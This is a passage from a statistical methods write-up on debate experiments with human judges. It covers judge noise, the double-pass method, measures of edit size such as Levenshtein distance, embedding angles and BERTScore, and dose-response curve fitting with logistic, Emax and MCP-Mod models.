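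Perception researchers can often repeat items within minutes. *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* used blocks of 50 trials in which the last 25 repeated the first 25 in shuffled order. A written argument is much easier to remember than a noisy visual pattern, so debate experiments need stronger precautions against judges remembering repeated items.

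One remedy is to delay the second rating. In *Layman versus Professional Musician*, listeners rated 166 recordings of singing and rated them again 8 to 15 days later. A delay adds expense, and some judges won't come back. It also gives people time to change their minds for good reasons, and the analysis will count those changes as noise.

Filler arguments placed between the two readings make it harder for a judge to recall the first verdict within one session. If each argument takes four minutes, ten fillers add 40 minutes, and the judge may be tired by the second reading. The fillers can be other arguments from the same experiment, so the time spent on them need not be wasted.

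Using different judges for each version eliminates memory effects, but the researcher can no longer measure individual shifts and usually loses some precision, as the corrections of 0.0044 and 0.0012 illustrate. This is often acceptable for a protocol that relies on the share of raters who agree. If a single expert will decide every question, the researcher has to repeat texts with that expert and accept the risk that memory affects the verdicts. Comparing null disagreement at a short and a long delay gives some idea of that risk. Higher disagreement at the long delay suggests that memory reduced it at the short one, although a change of mind could also explain the difference.

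### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised a way to divide up disagreement between judges in their book *Noise* (2021). One of their examples is a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 cases (passage quoted in Simple Justice, *The Sound of Uniqueness*, 2021). Kahneman told the bank UBS that sentences for a single case could range from 15 days to 15 years.

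*Level noise* is variation in how harsh or lenient judges are on average. *Pattern noise* is variation in how judges respond to particular cases, as when a generally harsh judge is lenient towards fraud. *Occasion noise* is another name for trial-to-trial noise. Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book *Noise* gives the example of a judge who is tired or hurried one day and rested the next.

These sources of noise add up as variances. Suppose half of all judges are like A and half are like B, and they accept two arguments with these probabilities:

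| | Argument 1 | Argument 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Judge B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The judges' averages are 0.05 above and below the overall average of 0.55, so level noise has a variance of 0.05² = 0.0025. From the averages alone, we would expect A to accept argument 1 with probability 0.65 (0.55, plus 0.05 for the judge and 0.05 for the argument). The actual probability is 0.90, which is 0.25 away from the expected value, and the other three cells differ from theirs by the same amount. Stable pattern noise therefore has a variance of 0.25² = 0.0625. Occasion noise is the average of p(1 − p) over the four cells, which is 0.18.

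The total variance is 0.245. For yes/no verdicts, the chance of disagreement is twice the variance, so two judges drawn at random disagree about the same argument 49% of the time, and one judge who reads it twice gives different verdicts 36% of the time. If each judge gives only one verdict per argument, the researcher can separate out the level noise of 0.0025 but can estimate stable pattern noise and occasion noise only as a combined 0.2425. A regression with repeated verdicts can estimate all three at once.

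Human labels for AI benchmarks raise the same difficulty. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) measured noise in answers to questions such as whether a sentence is plausible. Each annotator gave at most one label per question, so the study could not isolate occasion noise. It measured level noise as the standard deviation of the annotators' average labels, which includes some chance variation. If annotators with identical standards each answered 100 questions, with a 0.5 chance of yes on every one, their averages would still have a standard deviation of 0.05.

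Kejriwal and colleagues also found a problem with measuring pattern noise by the spread of the questions' average labels. If everyone agrees that 60 sentences are plausible and 40 are not, that spread is 0.49, even though there is no noise. They instead take the standard deviation of the labels for each question and measure how much it varies from question to question. The result is zero both when everyone agrees and when every question splits the annotators evenly, so it can't measure how much judges disagree. The rates at which judges disagree with themselves and with each other avoid both problems.

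Several studies have compared people's agreement with themselves to their agreement with others. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, participants rated unfamiliar faces in two blocks. For gender, a person's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.87 on average, and different people's ratings correlated at 0.79. For dominance the figures were 0.62 and 0.37, so much of the disagreement between people was stable. Listeners in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* were less consistent in rating how much they liked a voice, with an average self-correlation of 0.49. Between 59% and 75% of the stable variation reflected private taste, even excluding differences in how generously people rated overall.

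How much people's judgements agree also depends on the question. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reports that shared variation was larger than private variation for simple judgements such as masculinity, and smaller for complex ones such as trustworthiness. Yes/no answers showed more shared variation than rating scales. Judging whether an argument is convincing seems more like judging trustworthiness than masculinity, so I expect substantial pattern noise among debate judges, but none of these studies tested written arguments.

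### The double-pass method

Perception researchers have measured trial-to-trial noise since at least the 1960s, when Green studied how consistently people judged faint sounds. Burgess and Colborne developed the approach for vision in 1988. In a *double-pass* experiment, people go through a series of items twice, often in a different order the second time, and judge each item both times. The researcher records how often they answer correctly and how often they give the same answer both times.

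The model assumes that each item produces an internal response on a single scale, and that a person says yes when the response exceeds a threshold. Part of the response comes from the item and is the same on both passes. The rest is internal noise, which is drawn anew on each pass. Researchers usually express internal noise as a ratio, γ, which is its standard deviation divided by that of the variation between items (called external noise).

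If the items' strengths follow a normal distribution centred on the threshold, a person gives the same answer twice 100% of the time with no internal noise, about 76% of the time when γ = 0.6, and 67% when γ = 1. Noisier judgements of items far from the threshold can produce the same consistency, so the method also needs to measure accuracy.

Burgess and Colborne estimated γ at about 0.75 for a simple visual detection task. Lu and Dosher (1999) describe this result as an extra source of noise about 0.6 to 0.8 times as large as the noise the experimenters added to the image. A later survey of sensory experiments, many with more complex tasks, found an average γ of 1.35, with participants giving the same answer on both passes 70% to 84% of the time.

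The measurement closest to reading comes from *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* (Diependaele, Brysbaert and Neri, 2012). It used data from 39 people who decided whether strings of letters were real Dutch words. The first block of 500 strings appeared again as block 50. For most participants, this was several weeks and more than 20,000 decisions later, so they were unlikely to remember their answers. Practice had only a small effect, with accuracy rising by 5% for words and falling by 2% for non-words between the two blocks.

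Participants gave the same answer on 83% of the repeated strings, with 90% agreement for non-words and 76% for words. For the rarest words, consistency was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The typical γ was around 0.6, and the method's precision is about 10% to 20%. Overall consistency was higher than the 76% in the example with the same γ because most strings were clearly words or clearly not.

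These figures limit how well any model can predict individual answers, and Diependaele and colleagues put that limit between 83% and 91%. If every string were equally uncertain, a disagreement rate of 17% would mean 2p(1 − p) = 0.17, so people would give their more likely answer 91% of the time. If people were instead certain about 66% of the strings and guessed on the other 34%, even a perfect model would be right only 83% of the time. The same limits would apply to a debate experiment with 17% disagreement on null edits, so a model that predicted 85% of its judges' individual verdicts might be close to the best possible.

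Debate researchers can use the method even if they don't know the correct answers to their questions. If argument strengths follow a normal distribution, the threshold and γ can be estimated from the overall share of yes verdicts and the share of arguments accepted on both passes. Suppose judges accept half of all arguments overall and a third of them on both passes. They must then also reject a third on both passes, so their verdicts agree two thirds of the time, which gives a γ of 1.

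## Measuring the size of an edit

Slopes and sensitivity bounds depend on edit size, so an error in measuring it affects both. Researchers can count changed words, compare numerical representations of the original and edited texts, or use a model to check whether one text contradicts the other. These methods can rank the same two edits in opposite orders.

In the argument "The bridge is safe because the test load exceeded the design limit", inserting "not" before "safe" is a one-word edit that reverses the claim. Moving the reason to the front, as in "Because the test load exceeded the design limit, the bridge is safe", counts as eight word edits but keeps the meaning.

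### Counting edits

The *Levenshtein distance* between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. In words, ignoring capitals and punctuation, the distance is 1 for inserting "not" and 8 for moving the clause. The move takes 8 operations because the shortest way to make it is to delete the four words "the bridge is safe" from the front and insert them at the end. The distance rises to 10 if "because" and "Because" count as different words, and so do "limit" and "limit,". In characters, including spaces but ignoring capitals and the comma, the distance is 4 for inserting "not" and 38 for moving the clause.

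Software finds the minimum by filling in a table. Each cell holds the distance between the first few words of the original and the first few words of the edited text. If the last words of the two fragments match, the cell copies the value diagonally above and to the left. Otherwise it takes the smallest of its three neighbours (above, left and diagonal) and adds 1. For "bridge is safe" and "bridge is not safe", the table is:

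| | (start) | bridge | is | not | safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| bridge | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| is | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| safe | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom right cell is the answer, 1.

Eight edits may seem too many for moving one clause. Some machine translation metrics count moving a block of words as a single operation. Under those metrics, both edits to the bridge sentence would have size 1, so the measure would still not distinguish the edit that reverses the claim from the harmless one.

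### What a bound needs from the measure

A sensitivity bound is a number L such that |Δ| ≤ L · d for every edit in a stated set. No value of L works if the set includes an edit that changes the verdict probability but has distance zero. This rules out measures that ignore word order. For example, "The test load exceeded the design limit because the bridge is safe" turns the original's evidence into a consequence, but it contains the same words, so the distance based on word counts is zero. Its Levenshtein distance from the original is 10.

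The distance should also be the same in both directions, since undoing an edit moves the verdict probability back by the same amount. And it should satisfy the *triangle inequality*: for any texts x, y and z,

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z).

In other words, a detour through y is never shorter than the direct route. A distance with all these properties is a *metric*.

The triangle inequality matters when a debater makes several edits in a row. If the bound holds for each edit, the verdict probability cannot move by more than L times the sum of the edit sizes. Under a metric, the distance from the original text to the final text is at most that sum, so applying the bound to this distance gives a limit at least as tight. When the inequality fails, this limit can be looser than the one from summing the edits, even though both apply to the same overall change in the text.

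Word Levenshtein distance is also useful because an eight-word edit always breaks down into eight one-word edits. If each one-word edit shifts the verdict probability by at most 0.01, an eight-word edit can shift it by at most 0.08. But the 0.01 limit must also hold for the half-edited texts in between, and many of those will be ungrammatical sentences that no experiment has tested.

### Dividing by length

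Changing one word seems to matter more in a 12-word sentence than in a 600-word argument, so many analysts divide the distance by the length of the text. Dividing by the longer length, the shorter length or the sum of the two breaks the triangle inequality. Suppose the texts are "Clearly safe", "Clearly safe, clearly" and "Safe, clearly", ignoring capitals and punctuation. The first and second differ by one insertion, the second and third by one deletion, and the longer text in each pair has three words, so each distance is 1/3. The distance between the first and third is two substitutions in two words, or 1, which is more than the sum of the other two distances, 2/3.

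Marzal and Vidal proposed a better version in 1993. It divides the number of edits by the number of steps in the whole route, counting each kept word as a step, and uses the route with the smallest ratio. The direct distance in the example becomes 2/3 (delete "clearly", keep "safe", insert "clearly"), so the inequality holds. For the bridge sentence, the distance is 1/13, or 0.077, for inserting "not" and 8/16, or 0.5, for moving the clause. Fisman, Grogin and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Normalized Edit Distance with Uniform Operation Costs is a Metric* that this distance is a metric when every operation has the same weight, which had been unclear for decades.

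Dividing edit distance by the length of the longer text does little harm when the two texts are similar in length, as they usually are after a synonym swap. The *Non-Metric Space Library Manual* (2015) reports that violations of the triangle inequality are infrequent in such cases.

Whether to normalise edit size by argument length depends on how judges respond, which nobody knows in advance. If adding "not" reverses the claim in both a 12-word and a 600-word argument and shifts the verdict by the same amount, the shift per normalised unit is 46 times as large in the longer one. Recording the raw count and the argument's length separately is safer, because analysts can then use the model to test whether length matters.

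### Angles between embeddings

The models that produce embeddings are trained to give similar texts similar lists of numbers. *Cosine similarity* compares two such lists x and y by the angle between them:

cos θ = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖).

Here x · y is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the length ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), x · y is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity, cos θ, is 24/25, or 0.96. The *cosine distance*, 1 − cos θ, is 0.04, and the *angular distance*, θ, is about 16 degrees.

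Cosine distance is the more common of the two, but it isn't a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. For three embeddings pointing in directions 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the cosine distance is 0.29 from the first to the second and from the second to the third, but 1 from the first to the third. The corresponding angles, 45, 45 and 90 degrees, add up exactly. Van Dongen and Enright (2012), in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*, show that the inequality fails for any function of the angle that starts at zero and curves upwards, as 1 − cos θ does. They also prove that the angle and √((1 − cos θ)/2) are both metrics.

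The curvature is a serious problem for a sensitivity bound. Suppose the verdict probability shifts by 0.002 for every degree of change. A 20-degree edit then shifts it by 0.04 at a cosine distance of 0.060, a slope of 0.66. A 2-degree edit shifts it by 0.004 at a cosine distance of 0.0006, a slope of 6.6. The slope is ten times as steep for the smaller edit even though the judge is equally sensitive to both, and no finite L bounds the slope for arbitrarily small edits. Measured by angle, the slope is 0.002 per degree for edits of any size.

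Angular distance can still be zero for different texts. As *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) explains, it is a metric only if we treat lists that point in the same direction as identical. If a model gave two arguments the same direction but judges gave them different verdicts, a bound would be impossible.

A more common problem is that embeddings change little when the word "not" is added. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase, and the ninth placed them equally close. In a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the negation was closer than the paraphrase in about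 23% of cases.

Cao's example also shows that the units of a slope depend on the embedding model. The paraphrase is 35 degrees from the original in one model (gte-base-en-v1.5) and 20 degrees in another (e5-base-v2). If the paraphrase shifted the verdict probability by 0.06, the slope would be 0.0017 per degree in the first model and 0.0030 in the second. A bound stated "per degree" therefore can't be interpreted without the name and version of the model.

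### BERTScore

A single embedding of a long argument may barely change when one word is edited. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) instead compares tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets an embedding that depends on the text around it. For every token in the original, the method finds the most similar token in the edited text, and the average of these similarities is the recall, R. Doing the same from the edited text to the original gives the precision, P. The score is F = 2PR/(P + R), and 1 − F can serve as a distance.

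For the bridge sentence, treat each word as one token and use invented similarities. Suppose that after "not" is inserted, each of the 12 original words matches its counterpart at 0.97 and the best match for "not" is 0.60. Recall is then 0.97, precision is (12 × 0.97 + 0.60)/13 = 0.942, and F is 0.956, which gives a distance of 0.044. If every word matches at 0.95 after the clause moves, the distance is 0.05. The two distances are almost equal, although by word count the clause move was eight times the size of the insertion.

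Raw scores tend to bunch near the top of the scale. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues therefore estimate a baseline b, the average score of a million randomly paired sentences, and rescale each score to (F − b)/(1 − b). With b = 0.85, a score of 0.956 becomes 0.71. Analysts can adapt this to whole-text embeddings by dividing each distance by the average distance between unrelated arguments. For every model, 0 then means identical embeddings and 1 means the average distance between unrelated arguments, although the values in between may still differ from model to model.

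Such scores share the embeddings' weakness with negation. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, measured how strongly several scores react to different kinds of edit. BLEURT-20, a trained metric for judging generated text, reacted far less to a negation (0.15) than to an unrelated sentence (0.81). It also reacted more to putting a whole sentence into lower case (0.08) than to replacing its numbers (0.05). They retrained a small version of BLEURT on negated and paraphrased sentences, which raised its reaction to negation to 0.93. The retrained version still reacted only weakly to replaced numbers (0.09), and less than to misspellings (0.28), so changing a load limit from 40 tonnes to 400 would barely affect either version's score.

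### Contradiction scores

An *inference model* takes two texts and estimates how likely the second is to follow from the first, to contradict it, or to do neither. A good one would give the bridge sentence with "not" a high probability of contradiction and the reordered version a low one. Of the measures covered here, only this one is designed to make that distinction.

A contradiction score is a poor measure of an edit's size. Every text that doesn't contradict the original scores near zero, however different it is. The score also breaks the triangle inequality. "The bridge is red" is compatible with "The bridge is painted", which is compatible with "The bridge is blue". But the first and last contradict each other, so the distances would be roughly 0, 0 and 1.

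Inference models make mistakes too. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) reports that BERT-large, a language model from 2018, was right on 67.5% of pairs containing negation in one test set and 50.0% in another. Random guessing among the second set's three labels would be right a third of the time. Newer models may do much better, but researchers should check this on a hand-labelled sample of their own edits. The score works best as a filter that flags suspicious edits for human review.

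### Error in the distance

Suppose the average absolute shift rises in a straight line with true edit size d, with slope β. The analyst records d + e, where e is random error unrelated to the true size and to the shift. In a large sample, the fitted slope is

β · var(d) / (var(d) + var(e)).

The error spreads the points out horizontally without changing the shifts, so the line gets flatter. The fraction multiplying β is the *reliability* of the measure. If the standard deviation of true sizes is 3 units and the error's is 1.5, the reliability is 9/(9 + 2.25) = 0.8, and a true slope of 0.010 appears as 0.008, making judges look more stable than they are. An analyst who knows the reliability can correct this by dividing the fitted slope by it.

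A word count measures the number of words changed without error, but it has a lot of error as a measure of how different the two texts seem to a reader. To measure perceived difference, a researcher can have several readers rate it and average their ratings. If one reader's ratings have an error variance of 2.25 and a reliability of 0.8, averaging the ratings of three independent readers lowers the error variance to 0.75 and raises the reliability to 0.92.

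The correlation between two measures equals their reliability when their errors are independent and equal in size. The errors in distances from two embedding models are probably not independent, so their correlation would overstate their reliability. All nine models in Cao's comparison gave the negated sentence a similarity of at least 0.93, and such shared mistakes raise the correlation without making either measure more accurate.

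Recording the size that a researcher requested has a different effect. A writer asked for five-word edits may produce edits of four to six words, so the actual size varies around the target. This variation does not flatten a straight line fitted to the target size, provided the deviations are unrelated to the target. Recording the actual size is still better, since it takes no extra effort.

Errors in recorded edit size can make the fitted line too flat, but they can also inflate the largest slope and so make the sensitivity bound too high. For example, an edit of size 4 that shifts the verdict probability by 0.04 has a slope of 0.010. If its size is recorded as 2, the slope doubles to 0.020; if it is recorded as 6, the slope falls to 0.0067. The largest slope among many edits tends to come from one whose size was underestimated.

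### When larger edits are also different edits

Random error is easier to handle than the problem that arises because an edit's size is often related to what it does. Suppose an experiment contains synonym swaps that change two words and always shift the verdict probability by 0.01, and added qualifications that change ten words and always shift it by 0.09. A line through all the edits has a slope of 0.01 per word and predicts a shift of 0.06 for a seven-word synonym swap. But each kind of edit comes in only one size, so the experiment provides no evidence about the effect of size.

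In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023), Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer show that randomly assigning texts to readers is not enough to isolate the effect of one feature, because unmeasured features may vary along with it. Similarly, an experiment that randomly assigns judges to short and long edits estimates the effect of those particular texts. An analyst can attribute the difference to size only if no other relevant feature varies with size, or if the analysis accounts for those that do.

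A better design varies size within one kind of edit. For each argument, the researcher prepares nine synonym swaps that could all be made together, then creates versions with one, three and nine of them, choosing the swaps at random. The larger edits then contain more of the same kind of change. By repeating this with other kinds of edit, such as reordering clauses or adding filler, the researcher can estimate a separate slope of verdict shift against edit size for each kind. The filler edits also show how much length alone shifts verdicts.

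Fluency is hard to separate from the size of an edit, because each synonym swap may make the prose a little more awkward. An analyst measuring how far a debater can move a verdict by swapping synonyms should not adjust for this awkwardness, because it is part of the effect. Testing whether judges respond to wording apart from fluency requires extra versions of the argument that match in fluency but differ in the number of swaps.

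Even with random assignment, larger edits are more likely to change the meaning by accident. Suppose each swap has a 2% chance of doing so, edits that change the meaning shift the verdict probability by 0.30, and all other edits have no effect. Nine swaps then change the meaning in 16.6% of cases, so the mean absolute shift rises from 0.006 for one swap to 0.050 for nine. The resulting slope of about 0.0055 per swap would look like sensitivity to wording, even though the judges are responding sensibly to changed claims.

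Independent readers should therefore compare each edited version with its original, without seeing any verdicts, and say whether the claim or its support has changed. If they catch nine in ten of the altered versions and the researcher discards those, the false slope in this example falls to about 0.0007. They need to check edits of every size with equal care, because if they tire on long edits, most of the errors they miss will be where errors distort the slope most.

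### How well size predicts changed decisions

Most of the direct evidence comes from software, and it suggests that size alone is a weak predictor. In *Simpler becomes Harder*, Anschütz, Mosca and Groh (2024) ran classifiers on pairs of original and simplified sentences in English, German and Italian, and recorded when the label changed. Labels for topic, sentiment and similar qualities changed in about 20% of cases on average, and in up to 50% for one English collection. The rank correlation between edit size (character Levenshtein distance divided by the original's length) and the number of classifiers whose label changed was 0.34 in English and Italian and 0.35 in German. Squaring these correlations shows that size accounted for about 12% of the variation in ranks.

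The average edit was smallest for sentences on which no classifier changed its label, but among sentences with at least one changed label, it stayed level or fell as more classifiers changed theirs. In an Italian collection that recorded the type of each simplification, changes to single words altered labels at least as often as changes to whole phrases. Some simplifications also dropped information, and earlier work had found factual errors in such collections, so part of the correlation may reflect changed meaning.

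Combining several measures did not produce a general predictor in Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*. They edited 50 programming problems and checked whether language models still returned code that solved the original problem. Their composite measure of semantic shift is

The size of an edit is 0.40 × (distance between sentence embeddings) + 0.60 × (1 − BERTScore) + 0.40 × (contradiction probability) + 0.70 × (average cosine distance between matching spans of text).

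The paper describes the scale as running from 0 to 1, but the weights add up to 2.1. Inserting "not" in the bridge sentence, with invented component values of 0.02, 0.044, 0.95 and 0.05, gives a composite of 0.45. Moving the clause, with invented values of 0.03, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.30, gives 0.26. The composite ranks the two edits sensibly, but 85% of the first total comes from the contradiction term. A slope against the composite would therefore mix the effect of how much the text changed with the effect of how its meaning changed.

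In the experiment, the direction of the relationship depended on the kind of edit, so a single slope pooled over all three kinds would not have described any of them. As the researchers deleted more words, models became more likely to abandon the original solution. When the researchers replaced ordinary terms with obscure jargon, the composite shift was 0.61 standard deviations larger for prompts where models kept the original solution than for prompts where they abandoned it. For edits such as replacing "max" with "min", a larger composite shift was again associated with keeping the original solution, but a larger embedding distance between the prompts was associated with abandoning it. (One figure caption reverses the meaning of the signs, but the paper's text and footnote agree on this reading.)

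Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025), in *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, studied sentences such as "More students have been to Russia than I have", which sound fine but make no sense. One group rated how natural the sentences sounded, and another repaired them with as few edits as possible. The more word edits a repair took on average, the further the sentence's rating fell below that of a sensible control, with a correlation of 0.49. The study measured ratings of naturalness, so it provides little evidence about verdicts on arguments. Edit distance also seemed to overstate how much moving a clause to the front mattered to readers.

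### Choosing a measure in advance

An analyst who tries several measures and reports the one with the clearest slope will sometimes find a slope where none exists. With five unrelated measures, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. Before collecting verdicts, researchers should therefore name one primary measure and record how they will split the text into words and which version of any model they will use. They can use a pilot study to choose the measure, provided they leave its verdicts out of the main analysis.

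The choice of measure can depend on how the edits are made. For edits built from separate changes, such as synonym swaps or inserted phrases, the number of changed words should be the primary measure and angular distance in a named embedding model the second. For free paraphrases, angular distance should come first and normalised edit distance second, because much of the changed-word count comes from reordering. In both cases, the researcher estimates slopes separately for each kind of edit, and readers decide which edits preserve meaning.

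The two measures are easier to compare when each slope is stated per standard deviation of edit size. A slope of 0.004 per word with a standard deviation of 3 words gives 0.012, and a slope of 0.0008 per degree with a standard deviation of 12 degrees gives 0.0096, so the two agree well. If the slope per degree were near zero, the paper should report that too and keep the word count as its main test.

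## Fitting a dose-response curve

Pharmacologists give groups of patients different doses of a drug and fit a curve to the responses, which lets them predict the effect of doses in between. An analyst can use the same methods by treating edit size as the dose, the verdict probability as the response, and the original text as the placebo. A count of changed words can serve as the dose under the European Medicines Agency's *Qualification Opinion of MCP-Mod as an efficient statistical methodology* (2014), which endorsed one of these methods and allows a dose to be any single quantity whose values have an order and whose differences have a clear meaning.

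A larger dose of a drug contains more of the same substance, but edits differ in content as well as size, so two ten-word edits may push verdicts in opposite directions. A curve for the average shift suits edits that all favour the same verdict. For neutral rewordings, the model must also describe how widely shifts vary around that average.

### The logistic model

The simplest model is a logistic regression with one intercept per argument:

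log-odds of p(i, v) = α(i) + β · d(i, v).

The intercept α(i) is the log-odds of a yes verdict on the original text of argument i. Originals and null edits have size zero, so the model always predicts a shift of zero for them.

The coefficient β is the change in log-odds per word. If β = 0.08, each changed word multiplies the odds of a yes by 1.083, and a ten-word edit adds 0.8 to the log-odds. That edit raises the probability p of a yes from 0.50 to 0.69, but only from 0.90 to 0.95. For small edits, p shifts by about β · p(1 − p) per word, which is at most β/4, or 0.02 here.

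Giving each argument its own intercept keeps differences between arguments out of β. Suppose judges accept a strong argument with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.4, and no edit has any effect. If the strong argument's edits change about two words and the weak one's about nine, a line with a single intercept fitted to the edited versions falls by about 0.26 log-odds per word.

Estimating a separate intercept for each argument biases the estimate of β when each argument has few verdicts. With one verdict on each original, one on its edited version, and all edits the same size, the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to twice the true value as the number of arguments grows. The bias is small when each argument has dozens of verdicts. Conditional logistic regression avoids this bias by comparing verdicts only within arguments.

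### Other curve shapes

A more general model replaces β · d with a function f(d) that equals zero at size zero. The usual choices are:

| Curve | f(d) | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | β · d | Every extra word adds the same amount |
| Emax | Emax · d / (ED50 + d) | Extra words add less and less, up to a limit |
| Hill | Emax · d^λ / (ED50^λ + d^λ) | As Emax, but the curve can start flat and then rise sharply |
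| Threshold | β · max(0, d − c) | Edits of up to c words have no effect |
| Monotone | Any f that never falls | Larger edits never have a smaller effect |
| Spline | Σ w(k) · B(k, d) | The curve is smooth |

In the Emax model, *Emax* is the largest possible change in log-odds and *ED50* is the edit size that produces half of it. With Emax = 0.8 and ED50 = 3 words, edits of one, three and nine words add 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to the log-odds. The Hill version has an extra exponent, λ. Setting λ = 3 changes those figures to 0.03, 0.40 and 0.77, so one-word edits have almost no effect. A review by the US Food and Drug Administration cites an analysis of 76 studies in which the plain Emax curve adequately described all but one of 33 drugs, but nobody has shown that judges follow the same curve.

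A threshold would let a debate protocol ignore small rewordings, but an experiment can locate it only roughly. An experiment that tests edits of three and nine words, for example, cannot distinguish a sudden step at four words from one at eight.

*Isotonic regression* fits the closest sequence that never falls, by averaging neighbours that are out of order. If the average shifts at four sizes are 0.02, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.08, with equal numbers of verdicts, the fitted values are 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.08. Because the fitted values can rise but never fall, noise alone often makes them rise. With four equally precise averages and no real effect, this happens three times in four, so a rising fit needs a separate significance test. *Monotone splines* add up smooth rising curves with non-negative weights, which gives a smooth curve instead of the steps that isotonic regression produces.

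A smaller effect from larger edits may also be real, for instance if judges notice heavy rewriting and distrust it. In simulations reviewed by the FDA, a test that assumes a rising response detected rising curves 76% to 95% of the time, but detected two curves that rose and then fell only 68% and 72% of the time.

An unrestricted spline is a weighted sum of simple curve segments B(k, d), with weights w(k), and can rise or fall. The software subtracts a penalty for curvature from the measure of fit to keep the spline from fitting noise. A very heavy penalty gives a straight line, and a very light one lets the curve pass close to every average. Splines are useful for checking the simpler curves, but they need many distinct edit sizes.

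### Choosing a shape without overfitting

If an analyst tries six curves and tests only the best-fitting one, the chance of a false positive rises. *MCP-Mod* (multiple comparison procedure and modelling) deals with this in drug trials. Bretz and colleagues proposed it in 2005, according to *Point and interval estimation of the target dose using weighted regression modelling* (2020). *Model-based dose finding under model uncertainty using general parametric models* (Pinheiro, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2013) extended it to yes-or-no outcomes.

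Before collecting data, the analyst writes down several candidate shapes, including guesses for parameters such as ED50. Each shape determines a *contrast*, a set of weights that sum to zero across the edit sizes and give the best chance of detecting that shape. The analyst then applies every contrast to the data and compares the largest result with a critical value that allows for the number of tests. If it exceeds that value, the analyst discards any shapes whose results do not, then fits the best remaining shape or averages the remaining ones. The guesses used in the test must stay fixed, because updating them from the data would raise the false-positive rate.

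In a hypothetical example, edits of 0, 1, 3 and 9 words have average log-odds of 0.40, 0.65, 0.72 and 0.72, each with an independent standard error of 0.10. For an Emax shape with ED50 = 1, the standardised effects are 0, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90. Subtracting their mean and scaling the results so that their squares sum to one gives weights of −0.787, −0.055, 0.311 and 0.531. The weighted sum of the four averages is 0.256, which is 2.56 standard errors above zero. The same calculation gives 1.72 standard errors for a linear shape and 1.13 for a step between three and nine words.

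The critical value for a single one-sided test at the 5% level is 1.645, and for three independent tests it would be 2.12. These three tests are correlated, so the critical value is about 1.9. Only the Emax shape exceeds it, although the linear shape would have passed if tested alone.

The procedure can show that an effect exists without identifying its shape. Pinheiro and colleagues reanalysed a migraine trial in which the share of patients free of pain after two hours was 10% on placebo, 25% on 10 mg, 19% on 20 mg and 36% on 200 mg. They tested four Hill curves and one quadratic curve, and all five were significant.

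Model averaging handles cases where several curves fit the data about equally well. It weights each curve using the *Akaike information criterion* (AIC), which adds 2 to the curve's misfit for every parameter. Lower values are better. Pinheiro and colleagues simulated data from an Emax curve and obtained AICs of 10.66 for an Emax curve, 11.07 for a quadratic curve and 24.22 for a straight line. Weights proportional to exp(−AIC/2) are then 55%, 45% and less than 0.1%. The straight line is clearly wrong, but the data hardly distinguish the Emax curve, which levels off, from the quadratic, which turns down.

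The candidate curves need to cover a wide enough range of shapes. In the FDA's review, the power to detect an effect was about 14 percentage points lower for a true shape that was not among the candidates. The EMA opinion mentions a rule of thumb of three to seven shapes, since including too many also reduces efficiency. For argument edits, I would include a straight line, an Emax curve that levels off early, a Hill curve that rises late, and a curve that rises and then falls.

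MCP-Mod needs only one estimate per edit size and the covariance matrix of those estimates. Pinheiro and colleagues show that it also works on differences from placebo, which suits a model with one intercept per argument. In their simulations, fitting the curve to the estimates was almost as accurate as fitting it to every individual outcome. To quantify uncertainty, they recommend drawing new sets of estimates from the fitted normal distribution and refitting the curve to each set. The resulting 90% intervals had close to the right coverage with as few as 30 patients per group, while standard intervals for the Emax model took 50 to 100 patients per group to reach similar coverage.

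As a second check, the analyst can compare the curves out of sample by fitting each to most of the data and predicting the rest. If the analyst holds out random verdicts, other verdicts on the same edited text remain in the training data, and a flexible curve can score well by fitting the quirks of that text. A better test holds out the verdicts on every edited version of an argument and keeps only those on its original, which supply the intercept.

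The usual score is the average logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each actual verdict. Differences in this score look tiny. If the true probability is 0.70, predicting 0.66 instead lowers the score by an average of 0.0036 per verdict, and that difference reaches two standard errors only with about 2,100 held-out verdicts. The standard error should be calculated from differences between arguments, because the model's predictions for verdicts on the same argument tend to be right or wrong together. When two curves predict about equally well, the simpler one is the safer choice. The candidate curves should include one with no effect.

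### When edits of one size push both ways

Upward and downward shifts in verdicts cancel in the average but widen the spread. A *location-scale model* estimates both, with one equation for the mean and another for the standard deviation. Bürkner (2025) fits one to data from 60 simulated patients in *Estimating Distributional Models with brms*. The true standard deviation of their symptom scores was 2 with treatment and 1 with placebo, and the model estimated 2.11 and 1.00.

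For edits, the model on the log-odds scale is

log-odds shift = β · d + u, where u has mean 0 and standard deviation τ · d^γ.

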